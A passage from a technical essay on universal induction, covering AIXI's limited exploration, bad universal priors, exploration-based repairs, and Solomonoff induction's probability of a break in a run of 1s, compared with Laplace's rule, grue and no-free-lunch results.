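All three programs agree with the history, and their combined weight is 7/16. If AIXI looks only one cycle ahead, it compares

Left: (4 · 1 + 2 · 1 + 1 · 0) / 7 = 6/7

Right: (4 · 0 + 2 · 2 + 1 · 0) / 7 = 4/7

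and presses Left. It gives a probability of 1/7 to a break, meaning that the trainer pays nothing for Left this time.

Suppose that the trainer gives a reward of 1 again. This rules out Stop, and AIXI is now certain that pressing Left will keep producing a reward of 1. Its expected reward for Right is now 4/6, still less than 1, so it presses Left again. Plain and Generous make identical predictions about Left, so pressing Left can never change their relative weights. If Generous is true, AIXI will predict every later reward correctly but receive only half the reward it could.

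A longer horizon changes this. With n cycles to go, pressing Left throughout earns n. Pressing Right once, and then staying with whichever button is better, has an expected total of

2/3 · (n − 1) + 1/3 · 2n = (4n − 2)/3.

This is more than n whenever n is at least 3, so AIXI would try Right. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that such agents explore when doing so raises their expected reward. But they don't explore enough to learn every environment.

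### What AIXI learns from its own history

The convergence theorem for M still holds along the actual history. If the environment is computable, AIXI's probabilities for the next observation and reward converge to the true ones with probability 1. The proof hardly changes because the actions are, in Hutter's words, "pure spectators".

Leike proves a similar result for rewards. Whatever policy an agent follows, the future reward it expects from that policy converges to the reward the policy actually brings. He adds that the agent is not guaranteed to learn the value of actions it does not take. If it underrates a policy that would bring much more reward, it may never find out.

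In the example, AIXI may never learn how the trainer would have responded to Right. Data about Left can still change its beliefs about Right indirectly, as when ruling out Stop raised the expected reward for Right from 4/7 to 2/3. But those data can't test Plain against Generous, which disagree only about Right, so their relative weights stay as the prior set them for as long as AIXI presses Left. Since the convergence result holds for any policy, a trainer who made the agent press Right could supply the missing evidence.

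Hutter noticed this gap in his original account. To choose the same actions as an agent that knows the environment, AIXI also needs accurate probabilities for the outcomes of actions it doesn't take. He gave a condition that would ensure this, but acknowledged that some relevant environments don't meet it.

All of these results assume that the true environment is among AIXI's hypotheses. This assumption is restrictive if the trainer is also an agent that reasons about AIXI. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) treats the other players in a game as part of each player's environment. It looks for sets of strategies such that a player who expects the others to use strategies from the set has a best strategy that is also in the set.

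The limits on M's total loss have no useful counterpart for an agent, because an agent's first action can determine all its later rewards, while a predictor's wrong first guess affects only one symbol. Hutter shows this with two simple environments. In one, starting with action 1 gives a reward of 1 in every cycle, and starting with action 0 gives no reward ever. In the other, the effects are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't do well in both.

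He also considers an environment in which only one action earns a reward. If there are about a million possible actions, 20 bits are enough to specify the right one. But an agent that tries them one by one may need about a million attempts, because each failure rules out only one action. A predictor, by contrast, sees the correct symbol after every guess, even when the guess is wrong.

Hutter could not fully recover the old bound even when he set AIXI the task of predicting a sequence. He treated each action as a guess at the next bit, gave a reward of 1 for each correct guess, and let AIXI look one cycle ahead. For a sequence with a complexity of K bits, AIXI makes at most a constant times 2^K wrong guesses. If K is 29, 2^K is about 537 million, while M's total loss is at most 29 bits plus a constant. Hutter suspected that the number of errors is roughly proportional to K, because he couldn't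 construct a sequence on which AIXI did worse, but he had no proof.

### Bad universal machines

Changing the universal machine can add at most a fixed number of bits to M's total log loss. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

A small change to the two-button example shows why. We replace Plain with Strict, a program of the same length under which the trainer gives a reward of 1 for Left but permanently stops giving rewards once AIXI presses Right. After Stop has dropped out, Strict has a probability of 2/3 and Generous has 1/3. Pressing Left for n cycles gives a total reward of n, while pressing Right for n cycles gives an expected total of 2n/3. A longer horizon no longer helps, and AIXI never presses Right. If Generous is true, AIXI is avoiding Right because of a penalty that does not exist.

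Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior" does the same for any computable policy. They take an ordinary universal prior and add an environment that is indistinguishable from it as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, this environment gives a reward of 0 forever. Following the policy produces no evidence against the added environment, so its probability never falls.

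Future reward is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and ε is a small number. The added environment has a probability of 1/(1 + ε), so departing from the policy gives an expected reward of at most ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.01, that is about 0.0099. AIXI therefore keeps to the policy whenever it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from doing so.

When ε is 0.01, the new machine needs only 7 extra bits to imitate the ordinary one. Switching to this machine would add at most 7 bits to a predictor's total loss, but it can determine every action AIXI takes.

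The policy can be a poor one, such as Leike and Hutter's example of a policy that guesses only every third bit of a sequence correctly. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would follow it, although tossing a coin would get half the bits right. The prior fails to enforce the policy only if AIXI looks a single cycle ahead, as in Hutter's error bound, because the threat of losing later rewards then has no effect.

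They also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a lifetime of m cycles and two actions. Their machine reads m extra random bits and swaps the agent's action for the other one in every cycle where the bit is 1. Whatever the agent does, the environment then receives every sequence of actions equally often on average. All policies therefore have the same expected reward, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

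Leike and Hutter call both machines unnatural, but they have no definition of a natural one. One could require that the machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short extra string but, as they point out, one would then have to choose the reference machine. The dogmatic machine might also meet this requirement, since a simple policy such as "always press Left" takes few bits to describe.

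### In what sense AIXI is optimal

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class of environments includes all computable ones, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that always takes the same action. If another policy does better than a given policy in some environment, there must be a history after which the two choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever if it doesn't. The other policy does worse in that environment, so it can't be at least as good in all of them.

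AIXI also gets the highest possible score on a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed. The measure averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. But the score depends on which universal Turing machine defines the prior. An AIXI built on one machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another machine's measure, and with some machines, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

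*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still treats AIXI as the upper bound on this measure. It states that no other agent has a higher expected reward under the universal prior, but that AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment. Leike and Hutter's results are consistent with this, but they show that it implies little about any particular environment when the prior is a bad one.

### Repairs that add exploration

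A less demanding goal is for an agent to act optimally in the long run. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) distinguishes a strong version, in which the agent's behaviour becomes optimal in the limit, from a weak version, in which the agent may keep exploring for ever, but less and less often. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI meets the weak version in all computable environments. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that it does not, and neither does any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior. Leike and Hutter attribute the failure to discounting, which forces the agent to start collecting rewards before it has explored enough to correct its prior.

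The 2011 paper constructs an agent that resembles AIXI but explores more, and this agent does meet the weak version. Another remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random according to their current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. In the two-button example, the agent would eventually act on Generous and press Right. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected gap between such an agent's future reward and the best possible future reward shrinks to zero.

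*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents Inq, an agent with a bounded horizon that achieves strong asymptotic optimality with probability 1. Inq explores at random, and more often when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that this works because there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so the exploration eventually dies away and leaves the agent with accurate beliefs about all its options. Simpler ways of exploring succeed only in a much narrower range of environments.

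These agents do not maximise expected reward under the prior, as AIXI does by definition. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* describes general proofs of optimality or convergence as difficult even for AIXI-like agents that do maximise an expected value.

Leike and Hutter also note that the extra exploration requires one of these agents to take actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They doubt that long-run optimality is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap. If Strict is true and the agent presses Right to find out, the trainer never gives reward again. Every action is then equally good, so the agent counts as behaving optimally from that point on.

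## How likely the universal prior considers a break

Suppose that a trainer has sent n 1s and nothing else. Up to a constant factor, M's probability that the next symbol is a 0 is

M(0 | 1^n) = 2^−K(n).

Here 1^n stands for a run of n 1s, and K(n) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that outputs the number n. The chance of a break therefore depends on the length of the shortest program that outputs its position. Hutter (2007) proved this in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* by finding lower and upper bounds that differ only by a constant factor.

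### Deriving the probability

For the lower bound, it is enough to find one program that produces the break. Take the shortest program for n and add c bits of fixed instructions: "write that many 1s, then a 0". This program has K(n) + c bits, so M(1^n 0) is at least 2^−(K(n) + c). M(0 | 1^n) is M(1^n 0) divided by M(1^n), and M(1^n) is at most 1. So

M(0 | 1^n) ≥ 2^−(K(n) + c).

For the upper bound, a program that writes n 1s and then a 0 can't be shorter than K(n) by more than a constant, because anyone could run it, count the 1s and recover n. This limits the weight of any single program, but M adds up the weights of infinitely many programs, and many long ones might together outweigh the shortest.

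They don't, because breaks at different steps exclude one another. A sequence has its first 0 in only one place, so

M(0) + M(10) + M(110) + M(1110) + … ≤ 1.

Probabilities that add up to at most 1 can be used to build a code. For example, if four events have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 have lengths of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, which are minus the base-2 logarithms of the probabilities. A standard theorem extends this to any such list of probabilities that a program can approximate from below, with c′ extra bits per codeword. The values M(1^n 0) form such a list, so each n has a self-delimiting description of about −log₂ M(1^n 0) + c′ bits. K(n) is the length of the shortest such description, so it can't be greater than this, and M(1^n 0) is therefore at most 2^(c′ − K(n)).

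The last step is to divide by M(1^n), which is never less than 2^−L, where L is the length of the program "write 1 forever". This gives

M(0 | 1^n) ≤ 2^(c′ + L − K(n)).

None of c, c′ and L depends on n, so the two bounds together give the result.

Hutter shows that, for sequences in general, the probability of a wrong symbol at step n is at least 2^−K(n) and at most 2^(2k − K(n)), up to constant factors, where k is the length of the shortest program that writes the first n symbols. For a run of 1s, k never exceeds a fixed number of bits, which gives the formula above. The same holds for any other computable pattern, such as the digits of π, but the constant is larger for a more complicated pattern.

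### Breaks after round numbers

Some large numbers have short descriptions. A program for 2^20, or 1,048,576, needs only the number 20 and the instruction "two to the power of". In the self-delimiting code used earlier for step numbers, 20 takes about 9 bits, so if the instruction takes another 10, the total is about 19. A number of similar size with no short description takes about 29 bits, because the program has to contain its 20 binary digits and mark where they end. The 10-bit difference makes a break after exactly 2^20 ones about a thousand times as probable as a break after the other number of ones.

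Most numbers have no short description. There are fewer than 2^15 programs shorter than 15 bits, so fewer than one in 32 of the numbers up to 2^20 can have a program that short. Close neighbours of a round number also have short descriptions, since "2^20 plus 1" takes only a few more bits than "2^20". Other numbers have short descriptions that nobody recognises. K is not computable, so no general procedure can confirm that a number lacks a short description. M's probability of a break may therefore jump at a step that looks ordinary to every observer.

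Hutter admits that this caution on "magic" dates looks odd, but he does not find it absurd. Programmers expected major software failures on 1 January 2000, eclipses come at regular intervals, and the number of cells in an early embryo doubles repeatedly. Simple numbers also appear unusually often on the web. He adds that nothing exceptional happens on most simple dates.

Whether the caution helps depends on the trainer. A trainer who chooses the step of the break in advance may well prefer 1,000 to 1,037, and M's weights fit that preference. But there is no reason to expect a tired trainer to slip at a number with a short description. And if the trainer picked the step at random from 1 to 1,024, someone who knew this would give a 0 a probability of 1/24 after 1,000 1s. The formula gives about 1 in 100,000 if 1,000 has no shorter description than its digits. The two figures are compatible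 only because of the formula's constant factor, which has to allow for every simple way in which a trainer might choose the step.

Hutter notes that observers often don't know when a sequence began. For example, nobody knows exactly how many ravens ornithologists have seen. An observer who doesn't know n has to average over its possible values, which smooths out the jumps. The trainer's predictor has received every symbol since the first, so its jumps remain.

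### Comparison with Laplace's rule

Under Laplace's rule, the chance of a break after n 1s is 1/(n + 2). Laplace believed that the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, so he put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215. This chance depends only on how large n is, not on whether n is a round number.

The table compares the two predictors. M's figures leave out the constant factor, so they are a better guide to how M's probability varies with n than to its absolute size.

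| 1s so far | Chance of a 0 under Laplace's rule | Chance of a 0 under M |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000, no short description | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| About 2^20, no short description | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 420 million |
| Exactly 2^20 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 380,000 |

When n has no short description, M's chance of a break at n is roughly 1/(n · (log₂ n)²), which is smaller than Laplace's 1/n. The difference matters in the long run because Laplace's chances (1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on) add up without limit, while the sum of M's chances is finite. Even with the higher chances at simple numbers, M's sum can't exceed 0.69 times the length in bits of the program "write 1 forever".

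Under Laplace's rule, the probability that n 1s are followed by k more is (n + 1)/(n + k + 1). After a million 1s, the chance of another million is about 1/2, and of another nine million about 1/10. The chance that the run never ends is zero, no matter how long it has lasted. Hutter considers this a serious fault in a theory of scientific evidence. If there are finitely many ravens, the rule gives "all ravens are black" a high probability only after someone has seen most of them, whereas scientists accept the claim after seeing a tiny fraction.

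The fault comes from the prior. Laplace's rule treats the symbols as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias and puts a uniform prior on all biases from 0 to 1. This gives "always 1" zero weight, which no amount of data can raise. Hutter fixes this by giving half of the prior to "always 1" and spreading the other half evenly over the biases. After n 1s, the chance that the next symbol breaks the run is then 1/(n + 2)², or about one in a million when n is 1,000, and the probability that the run never ends is (n + 1)/(n + 2).

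M behaves the same way, because "write 1 forever" is a program and has positive weight. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives a short proof. As n grows, M(1^n) can only fall, but it can't fall below 2^−L, so it approaches a positive limit. M's probability that the run never ends is that limit divided by M(1^n), which tends to 1. Any prior that gives "always 1" positive weight has this property, so it is neither a special merit of the universal prior nor evidence that the trainer will go on.

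The probability M assigns to a break at some later time also shrinks very slowly. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that it shrinks more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. However long the run, there are much larger numbers with short descriptions, such as 10^100 or 10^(10^100). After a million 1s, the program that breaks the pattern at step 10^100 still agrees with all the data and has the same weight as at the start. So M can assign a tiny probability to a break at the next step and a much larger one to a break at some point.

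The sum can also be infinite if other symbols come between those that follow the pattern. Suppose every second symbol is a 1 and the symbols in between are arbitrary. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some choices of the symbols in between, M's chance of a break tends to zero, but its chances over all the steps add up to infinity. The product of M's probabilities for a 1 at those steps is then zero, as with Laplace's rule. They imagine two people who watch the sunrise, one of whom also has a black box that produces unexplained data each day. The person with the box might become convinced that the sun will one day fail to rise, yet never be alarmed about tomorrow. No program can produce the in-between symbols that have this effect, and every computable measure gives the set of such sequences a probability of zero, so an ordinary trainer would not send one.

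### Breaks and Goodman's "grue"

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented a predicate that makes any run of observations support a break. An emerald is grue if someone has observed it and it is green, or if nobody has observed it yet and it is blue. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. If future cases resemble past ones, the next emerald should be green, but by the same reasoning it should be grue, and therefore blue.

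Each hypothesis about a break has the same form as "every symbol is grue", where a symbol is grue if it is a 1 at one of the first 1,000 steps or a 0 at a later step. If the first 1,000 symbols are all 1s, "every symbol is a 1" and "every symbol is grue" fit the data equally well, but the first predicts a 1 at step 1,001 and the second predicts a 0.

*Gruesome predictions* (Neth, 2026) describes an observer who is about to see two emeralds, each green or blue. The observer gives a probability of 1/3 each to two green emeralds, two blue ones, and one of each, and splits the 1/3 for one of each equally between the two possible orders. If the first emerald is green, the chance that the second is green is (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3, so the observer has learned from experience in the usual way.

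A second observer describes emeralds as grue, which here means green if seen first and blue if seen second, or bleen, which means the reverse. This observer gives probability 1/3 each to two grue emeralds, two bleen ones, and one of each. Two grue emeralds are a green one followed by a blue one, so if the first emerald is green, the chance that the second is green is only 1/3. Both observers give equal probability to each possible frequency, but they describe the emeralds in different words. Giving each of the four colour sequences a probability of 1/4 would make the choice of words irrelevant, but the observer would then learn nothing from the first emerald, because the chance that the second is green would be 1/2 whatever the first one was.

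One response is to require that the order of the observations not affect their probability. With three emeralds, the second observer's prior fails this requirement because it gives green-blue-blue a probability of 1/4 and blue-blue-green 1/12. But a speaker of the grue language can impose the same requirement on the order of grue and bleen, and then the first observer's prior fails. Neth sees a possible way to favour green that does not depend on language. If someone draws emeralds at random and their colours don't depend on when anyone looks at them, green-blue and blue-green should be equally likely. He also reports the subjectivist view that neither choice is objectively correct.

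This defence does not apply to the trainer, who sends the symbols in a definite order and may have fixed the step of the break in advance. Another problem, which Neth points out, is that a predictor that ignores order can never learn a simple alternation such as green, blue, green, blue. M can learn the alternation because it includes hypotheses in which order matters, but these also include "1,000 1s, then 0s".

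Solomonoff induction instead disfavors grue-like rules because they need longer programs. A program for "1 forever" is a simple loop, while a program for "n 1s, then 0s" also has to contain n. The extra length is about K(n) bits, so the 2^−K(n) result is roughly the weight M gives a grue-like rule relative to its ordinary rival.

The objection to this answer is that program length depends on the machine. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts "natural" universal machines with "gruesome" ones, on which the rule with the break has the shorter program. For example, an ordinary machine could be altered to swap 0 and 1 in everything it writes after step 1,000. The short loop would then produce 1,000 1s followed by 0s, and a program for 1s forever would have to contain the number 1,000 to undo the swap. Goodman similarly argued that a person who grew up with the words "grue"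 and "bleen" would need to mention a time to define "green".

### A machine with a one-bit code for the break

A more extreme machine shows how large the effect can be. Let U be an ordinary universal machine, and let V be a machine that begins by reading one bit. If the bit is 0, V writes 1,000 ones and then zeros forever. If the bit is 1, V treats the rest of its input as U would. V is universal because it can run any program for U with a 1 in front.

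Half of V's weight is on the break and half is on a copy of M_U, the universal prior of U. After 1,000 1s, V's prior M_V gives a 0 the probability

M_V(0 | 1^1000) = (1 + M_U(1^1000 0)) / (1 + M_U(1^1000)).

The numerator is at least 1 and the denominator is at most 2, so the probability is at least 1/2 and usually much higher. For example, if M_U assigns a probability of 1/100 to a string of 1,000 1s, M_V assigns the break a probability of at least 100/101, or about 99%.

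Every theorem about M still holds for M_V. Suppose the trainer sends a 1 at step 1,001 and never breaks the pattern. In the example, M_U has lost about 6.6 bits by step 1,000, while M_V has lost just under 1 bit. M_V then loses about 6.7 bits at step 1,001, which brings its total to 1 bit more than M_U's. The trainer's 1 rules out the special program, so the two predictors agree exactly from then on. The bounds on total loss allow this error because M_V's total is only 1 bit higher.

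The 2^−K(n) result also holds for M_V, because its constant factor can be large enough to cover the exception at n = 1,000. If K(1,000) on U is about 17 bits, the factor has to be around 50,000 or more. The result describes how M's probability falls off over infinitely many values of n, but doesn't determine the probability at any particular n.

The test considered earlier for AIXI's dogmatic machine, which requires short translating strings in both directions, would not rule out V. V imitates U with one extra bit, and U can imitate V with instructions that mainly specify the number 1,000, which takes about 17 bits.

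Hutter suggests putting our scientific knowledge in front of the data. This defeats V, because a record that doesn't begin with 1,000 1s eliminates the special program. But a small change to the machine restores the problem. Suppose a first bit of 0 now makes V run the rest of its input as U would until it has written 1,000 1s in a row, and then write only 0s. Whatever background knowledge comes before the trainer's run, half of the weight is on a 0 after the thousandth 1, unless that knowledge already includes a run of 1,000 1s that continued.

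Leike and Hutter use a similar construction to show that an observation that fits a general rule can lower the rule's probability. They mix a universal prior with three hypotheses. The first, with a weight of 1/2, is that every object will be neither black nor a raven. The second, with a weight of 1/4, is that every object will be a black raven. The third, with slightly less than 1/4, is that there will be one black raven and then only ravens of other colours. At first, the probability that all ravens are black is at least 75%. Observing a black raven eliminates the first hypothesis and leaves the other two almost equal, so the probability falls to about one half. They also prove that every universal machine has such cases, although not necessarily at the first observation.

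### Neth's dilemma

The usual defence of the choice of machine is that it stops mattering in the long run. Two priors converge if each gives positive probability to everything the other does. Any two universal priors, once normalised, meet this condition because each dominates the other, so they converge with probability 1. If the trainer sends a 1 at step 1,001, M_U and M_V agree completely from then on. If the trainer sends only 0s from that step, both become confident that the 0s will continue.

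*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* argues that this defence conflicts with another. Because M is not computable, its supporters recommend computable approximations, and Solomonoff called the ideal method a "gold standard" for these approximations. But Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable measure assigns probability zero to some computable sequence, and different measures may exclude different sequences. So two approximations might not satisfy the condition for convergence.

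Two approximations may even move further apart as they receive the same evidence. Neth cites a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that if one prior gives positive probability to something a second prior rules out, the first must also give positive probability to a future in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement. So relying on convergence requires a method that nobody can carry out, and anyone who uses approximations instead has no guarantee that the choice of machine will ever stop mattering. Even if everyone accepted the same machine, they could approximate its prior in different ways, and those approximations might not converge either.

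One reply is to accept only approximations that rule out the same things. But each would then exclude some computable sequences from the start, and the universal prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Another reply is that the approximations only estimate a person's real probabilities, which are given by M. Neth agrees that this would solve the problem if a person could have M as a prior. He doubts that anyone can, because it seems plausible that any physical agent can represent and act on only a computable prior.

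The dilemma is a strong objection to the claim that a usable version of the method is universal, but it matters less for simple breaks. A computable prior can give positive weight to "1 forever" and to "n 1s, then 0s" for every n. Any two such priors that put all their weight on these hypotheses converge on each of these sequences, so excluding other sequences causes no trouble here. But one prior may still give a break at step 1,001 a probability of 1/2 while another gives it one in a million, and convergence would not settle their disagreement before that step. The same is true of M_U and M_V, so the long-run guarantee offers little protection when a pattern breaks only once.

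Neth adds that his argument is a problem for people who want a prior free of personal assumptions, but poses no new problem for subjective Bayesians, who already accept that a prior expresses such assumptions.

### Why data alone cannot choose

Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, show that a predictor that tried to avoid these assumptions by relying only on how well each hypothesis fits the data would do no better than chance. They call a criterion objective if it depends only on the probabilities that hypotheses give to the observed data, and subjective if it ranks hypotheses without using the data. By this definition, a preference for simplicity is subjective even if everyone shares it.

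In their basic model, an agent predicts a 0 or a 1 in each period and scores 1 for each correct prediction. A deterministic rule produces the symbols, and the agent knows a countable list of rules that includes it. For every finite sequence, some rule on the list fits. An agent that judges rules only by how well they fit the past therefore always has some rules that fit perfectly and predict a 1 next, and others that fit perfectly and predict a 0. If it has no bias between the two groups, its long-run average score is 1/2, the same as from tossing a coin. More computing power would not help, since the model already puts no limit on the agent's reasoning.

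If the agent also ranks the theories in advance and uses the highest-ranked one that still fits, its average payoff is instead 1, provided that each theory has only finitely many others ranked equal to or above it. The agent works down the list, discards each theory when it fails, and eventually reaches the true rule or one that makes the same predictions from then on. A prior that gives every theory a positive weight provides such a ranking, so the universal prior is one solution among many.

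Under some rankings of theories, the agent never stops making mistakes. Suppose the agent compares two theories at the first step where they differ and prefers the one that predicts a 1. If the trainer sends only 0s, some theory that fits the past and predicts a 1 next always ranks above the true one, so the agent is wrong every time. Keeping each theory until it fails doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may keep choosing false theories and never try the true one.

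Gilboa and Samuelson also consider trainers who make random slips. If a slip happens in 5% of periods, even the true theory will be wrong about 5% of the time, while some needlessly complicated theory will fit every slip so far. An agent that insists on a perfect fit therefore discards the true theory and keeps switching between others. It does better to give up some fit, accepting any theory that has consistently been right in slightly less than 95% of cases and choosing among these by its prior ranking. Its long-run success rate is then close to 95%, the best possible.

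There are two main objections to their conclusion. First, their definition of "objective" is narrow. Someone who believes there are objective facts about which theories are simple will not regard a preference for simplicity as subjective, although V shows how hard it is to say what those facts are. Second, the guarantee does not fully carry over to agents that must compute their choices. For each such agent, some computable rule keeps the agent's success rate at or below 50% by computing the agent's prediction and producing the opposite. Gilboa and Samuelson find it counterintuitive to imagine the world simulating an agent's reasoning in this way. Their doubt also partly answers Neth, since Putnam's argument uses the same kind of sequence.

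Their theorem supports using some prior ranking, but it does not favour green over grue. Suppose that one agent ranks "1 forever" first and "1,000 1s, then 0s" second, while another agent reverses the order. If either theory is true, the agent that ranks it second makes a single mistake, at step 1,001, so both agents have a long-run average score of 1.

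## Why no method can foresee an arbitrary break

A predictor that ranks theories in advance still makes its one mistake at step 1,001. There is a short proof that no other method of predicting from the data alone can rule out that mistake.

### Two trainers with the same record

Suppose two trainers, Anna and Ben, have each sent the digit 1 a thousand times. Anna will send another 1 next, and Ben will send a 0.

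1. A forecast depends only on the symbols the predictor has seen and on whatever its designer fixed before the first one arrived.
2. Anna and Ben have sent the same symbols.
3. The predictor therefore makes the same forecast for both of them.
4. Their next symbols differ, so no forecast can be right about both.

If the forecast is a guess, it is wrong about either Anna or Ben. If it assigns probability p to a 0, the log loss is −log₂(1 − p) with Anna and −log₂ p with Ben. Either p or 1 − p is at most 1/2, so the predictor loses at least 1 bit with at least one trainer. Changing p to lower one loss raises the other. With p at 1/1000, the predictor loses 0.0014 bits with Anna and almost 10 bits with Ben. With p at 1/2, it loses 1 bit with each.

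The premise about forecasts follows from defining a predictor as a function of the observed string. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, point out that many standard learning algorithms take both data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions. A Bayesian predictor, for example, needs a prior. This doesn't affect the argument, because an observer who can't tell Anna from Ben has to use the same model for both. Guessing at random doesn't help either. A predictor that guesses 0 with probability r is right about Ben with probability r and about Anna with probability 1 − r, and these add up to 1 whatever r is. An observer could avoid this limit only by learning something about the trainers from outside the sequence.

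The premise about identical data requires both trainers to be possible. Someone who knew that no trainer ever stops before step 2,000 could safely ignore Ben. The argument therefore applies to arbitrary breaks, meaning those the observer's knowledge does not rule out.

Control engineers meet the same problem when they predict a machine's output from its past inputs and outputs. *Informativity for Data-driven Prediction* (2026) gives an example with two unrecorded internal variables. All the recorded inputs and outputs are 0, and the next input is also 0. The next output is 0 if the internal variables start at (0, 0) and 1 if they start at (1, 0). The system is the same in both cases, so even an engineer who knew its equations exactly could not predict the next output from this record. The paper then investigates when the data do determine the next output, given known upper limits on the system's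 complexity, which an observer of the trainer does not have.

### Unlimited computing power

The argument applies however the predictor arrives at its forecast. Any function from strings to forecasts gives only one forecast for a string of 1,000 1s, whether or not a program can compute the function. M is not computable, and it also has to give the same forecast for Anna and Ben. More computing power helps only when the observed symbols determine the break by a rule that is hard to work out.

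In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves two broader results about predictors that guess 0 or 1, again without requiring them to be computable. He counts a predictor as successful on a sequence if all its guesses are right from some step on.

Belot first shows that every predictor succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that they can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Since there are uncountably many sequences, the predictor fails on nearly all of them. It succeeds only on sequences formed by starting with a finite string and repeatedly adding the predictor's own next guess. Each finite string produces one such sequence, and there are only countably many finite strings. Belot also shows that every predictor has an "evil twin", which always makes the opposite guess, so the two never succeed on the same sequence.

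However, a predictor can succeed in Belot's sense without foreseeing a break. A predictor that always guesses 1 succeeds on every sequence with a single 0, even though it misses that 0. Belot also considers a weaker standard, which allows errors to continue forever as long as their share of all guesses shrinks to zero. The same predictor meets this standard when a trainer sends a 0 only at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, although it misses every 0.

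A theorem that Christopher Hardin and Alan Taylor published in 2008 seems to contradict this. Bajpai and Velleman describe it in *Anonymity in Predicting the Future* by imagining an agent at every moment of continuous time. Each agent sees everything a system has done before that moment and guesses its present state. The agents have a strategy that makes all but countably many of them right, whatever the system does. Countably many moments have a total length of zero, so the strategy is almost always right.

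The strategy, as Paseau explains in *Proving Induction* (2011), puts all possible histories of the world into one fixed order in which every collection of histories has a first member. The axiom of choice, a standard principle of set theory, guarantees that such an order exists but gives no way to construct it. At each moment, the agent guesses according to the first history in the order that fits the past. A wrong guess rules that history out, so any later mistake must come from a history further along the order. Every collection of errors therefore has an earliest member, just as every collection of histories has a first. On a continuous timeline, only a countable set of moments can have this property.

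The theorem doesn't help with the trainer. The trainer's symbols come in steps, and Paseau notes that when time is like the natural numbers, the strategy can be wrong at every step. Even in continuous time, a single break takes up only one moment, which is within the errors the theorem allows. For any given moment, there are two histories that agree until then and differ at that moment, and the strategy is wrong about at least one of them.

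### The smallest possible cost of a break

With more than two trainers, the same reasoning gives a number. Suppose there are N trainers, each of whom sends 1s until a first 0, and each of whom breaks at a different step from 1 to N. Let q(n) be the probability that a predictor gives at the start to a first break at step n. A sequence can have only one first break, so

q(1) + q(2) + … + q(N) ≤ 1.

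At least one of these N probabilities is therefore 1/N or less. The predictor's total loss up to and including the break is −log₂ q(n), so it loses at least log₂ N bits with at least one trainer. Its average loss over the N trainers is also at least log₂ N bits, because the average of −log₂ q(n) is lowest when all the probabilities equal 1/N.

If the break can come at any of 1,024 steps, the bound is 10 bits. A predictor can meet this bound exactly by spreading its probability evenly over those steps. The probability it assigns to a 0, which marks the break, is then 1/1,024 at step 1, 1/1,023 at step 2 if no break has come, and so on.

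| Step of the break | Chance given to a 0 at that step | Loss on the earlier 1s, in bits | Loss at the break, in bits | Total, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 513 | 1/512 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1/25 | 5.36 | 4.64 | 10 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

This predictor loses fewer bits on a late break, but only because it has already lost bits on the earlier 1s by assigning probability to a 0.

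A predictor could instead name one step, such as step 1,000. If the trainer picks the step at random from 1,024, this guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. A predictor that puts all its probability on step 1,000 has zero loss if it is right and infinite loss if it is wrong. If it puts half its probability there and spreads the rest evenly over the other 1,023 steps, it loses 1 bit when the break comes at step 1,000 and just under 11 bits otherwise. Its average loss is 10.99 bits, compared with 10 bits for spreading the probability evenly over all 1,024 steps.

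Predictors that only guess face a similar limit. Suppose one guesses 1 throughout an unbroken run until step 300, where it first guesses 0. It misses any break before step 300, and gives a false alarm at step 300 if the trainer breaks the run later. It avoids error only if the trainer breaks the run at exactly step 300. A predictor that guesses 0 more often catches more breaks but gives more false alarms.

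Even if the break could come at any of infinitely many steps, the probabilities a predictor assigns to those steps can't add up to more than 1. So its total loss can be b bits or less for at most 2^b of the possible breaks. If b is 10, that is at most 1,024 steps.

### Causes that are independent of the data

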